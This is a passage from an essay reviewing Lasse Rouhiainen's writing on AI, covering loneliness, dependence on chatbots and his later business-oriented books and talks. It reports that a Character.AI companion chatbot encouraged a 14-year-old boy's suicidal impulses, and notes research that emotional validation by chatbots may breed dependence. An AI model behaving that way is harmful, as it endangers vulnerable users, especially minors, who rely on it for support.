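Rouhiainen warns in the introduction that some very important challenges may arrive before people have time to understand or avoid them, unless they start early. He adds under question 4 that AI improves exponentially while people tend to think linearly, so they will find its achievements hard to imagine. If he is right about that, he should have been much less sure that AI would be limited to repetitive work.

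### Loneliness and addiction

Rouhiainen worries most that AI might make people lonelier, more isolated and too dependent on their devices. This is mainly what he means when he writes that AI could change us as a species.

Under question 84, Rouhiainen points to the harms of smartphones and social media, mentioning spine surgeons who see more patients with neck pain, psychologists in the United Kingdom who link heavy social media use to loneliness, and people who care more about "likes" on Instagram than about meeting anyone. He expects AI to make this worse. He predicts that assistants such as Siri will become able to do almost anything for their users, including talking to their friends, and that people who rely on them too much could lose the ability to form relationships. He recommends moderation.

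Neck pain and Instagram are weak evidence that the human species is changing. But Rouhiainen saw early that conversational AI might affect people's relationships, and later research gives him some support. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes a study of 1,000 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally attached to the chatbot. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT made anyone lonely. The effect may also change over time, as the title of HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* indicates.

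Addiction is harder to establish, because many people use a tool every day without being addicted to it. *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) suggests that personalised answers and emotional validation can make people dependent, but the article is a call for more research.

Moderation is much less useful advice for a child than for an adult who spends too long on the phone. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that a companion chatbot from Character.AI encouraged a 14-year-old boy's suicidal impulses, and that his mother sued the company after he died. Character.AI has since announced a two-hour daily limit and a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. Rouhiainen puts the responsibility on users, but the company could set those limits for all its young users at once.

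### The later books and talks

Rouhiainen's *CHATGPT* (2024) is much more narrowly about business than his 2018 book. The audiobook lasts eleven and a half hours, and its ten chapters cover industries, business processes, prompts, images, data analysis and strategy. None of the chapter titles is about fears, loneliness or superintelligence, whereas the earlier book had a whole chapter on fears, ethics and privacy.

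Rouhiainen still covers some risks. In its description on NetGalley's *CHATGPT* page (2024), the publisher promises an introduction to the technology's challenges and myths, and lists ethics and responsible use under custom versions of ChatGPT, which have a 41-minute chapter in the audiobook. A reader quoted in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* concluded that people in business need to understand ChatGPT's biases. Managers need to know about these risks if their company uses the product, but they are very different from the risks in Russell's argument.

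The title of the 2026 book, *Domina la inteligencia artificial antes de que ella te domine a ti*, sounds more alarming. It plays on the Spanish verb *dominar*, which can mean to master a skill or to rule over someone. But the threat in Alienta Editorial's summary is losing one's place at work to AI, rather than AI escaping human control. The publisher tells readers that they will either lead the change or be replaced, and that working without AI will become more and more difficult.

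The summary also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Alienta calls them colleagues and asks readers how many of these digital workers they need to manage. The summary doesn't cover what a manager should do when an agent does something nobody wanted, although anyone who puts one in charge of a company's email or payments will need to know. Some of the book's 101 strategies may deal with this, since the summary was written to sell the book and doesn't describe everything in it.

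Alienta says that AI will become a constant companion that knows its users and listens to them, and asks what people lose when the perfect relationship is artificial. This continues an older worry of Rouhiainen's. At the end of the 2018 book, he tells readers to let AI help them but not to let it take charge of their lives.

Rouhiainen seems to focus his talks on reassurance and practical use. A-Speakers says that his talk on careers helps audiences move "from fear to readiness" and helps organisations see AI as a catalyst for growth instead of a threat. None of the four talks it offers is about catastrophic risk. In a podcast interview on Podbean, he discussed other social questions, including education and how AI changes ideas of privacy. Companies that hire a speaker to help them adopt AI may not want a talk on human extinction, but they would benefit from hearing how an AI agent can go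 wrong, which is the kind of practical subject he usually teaches.
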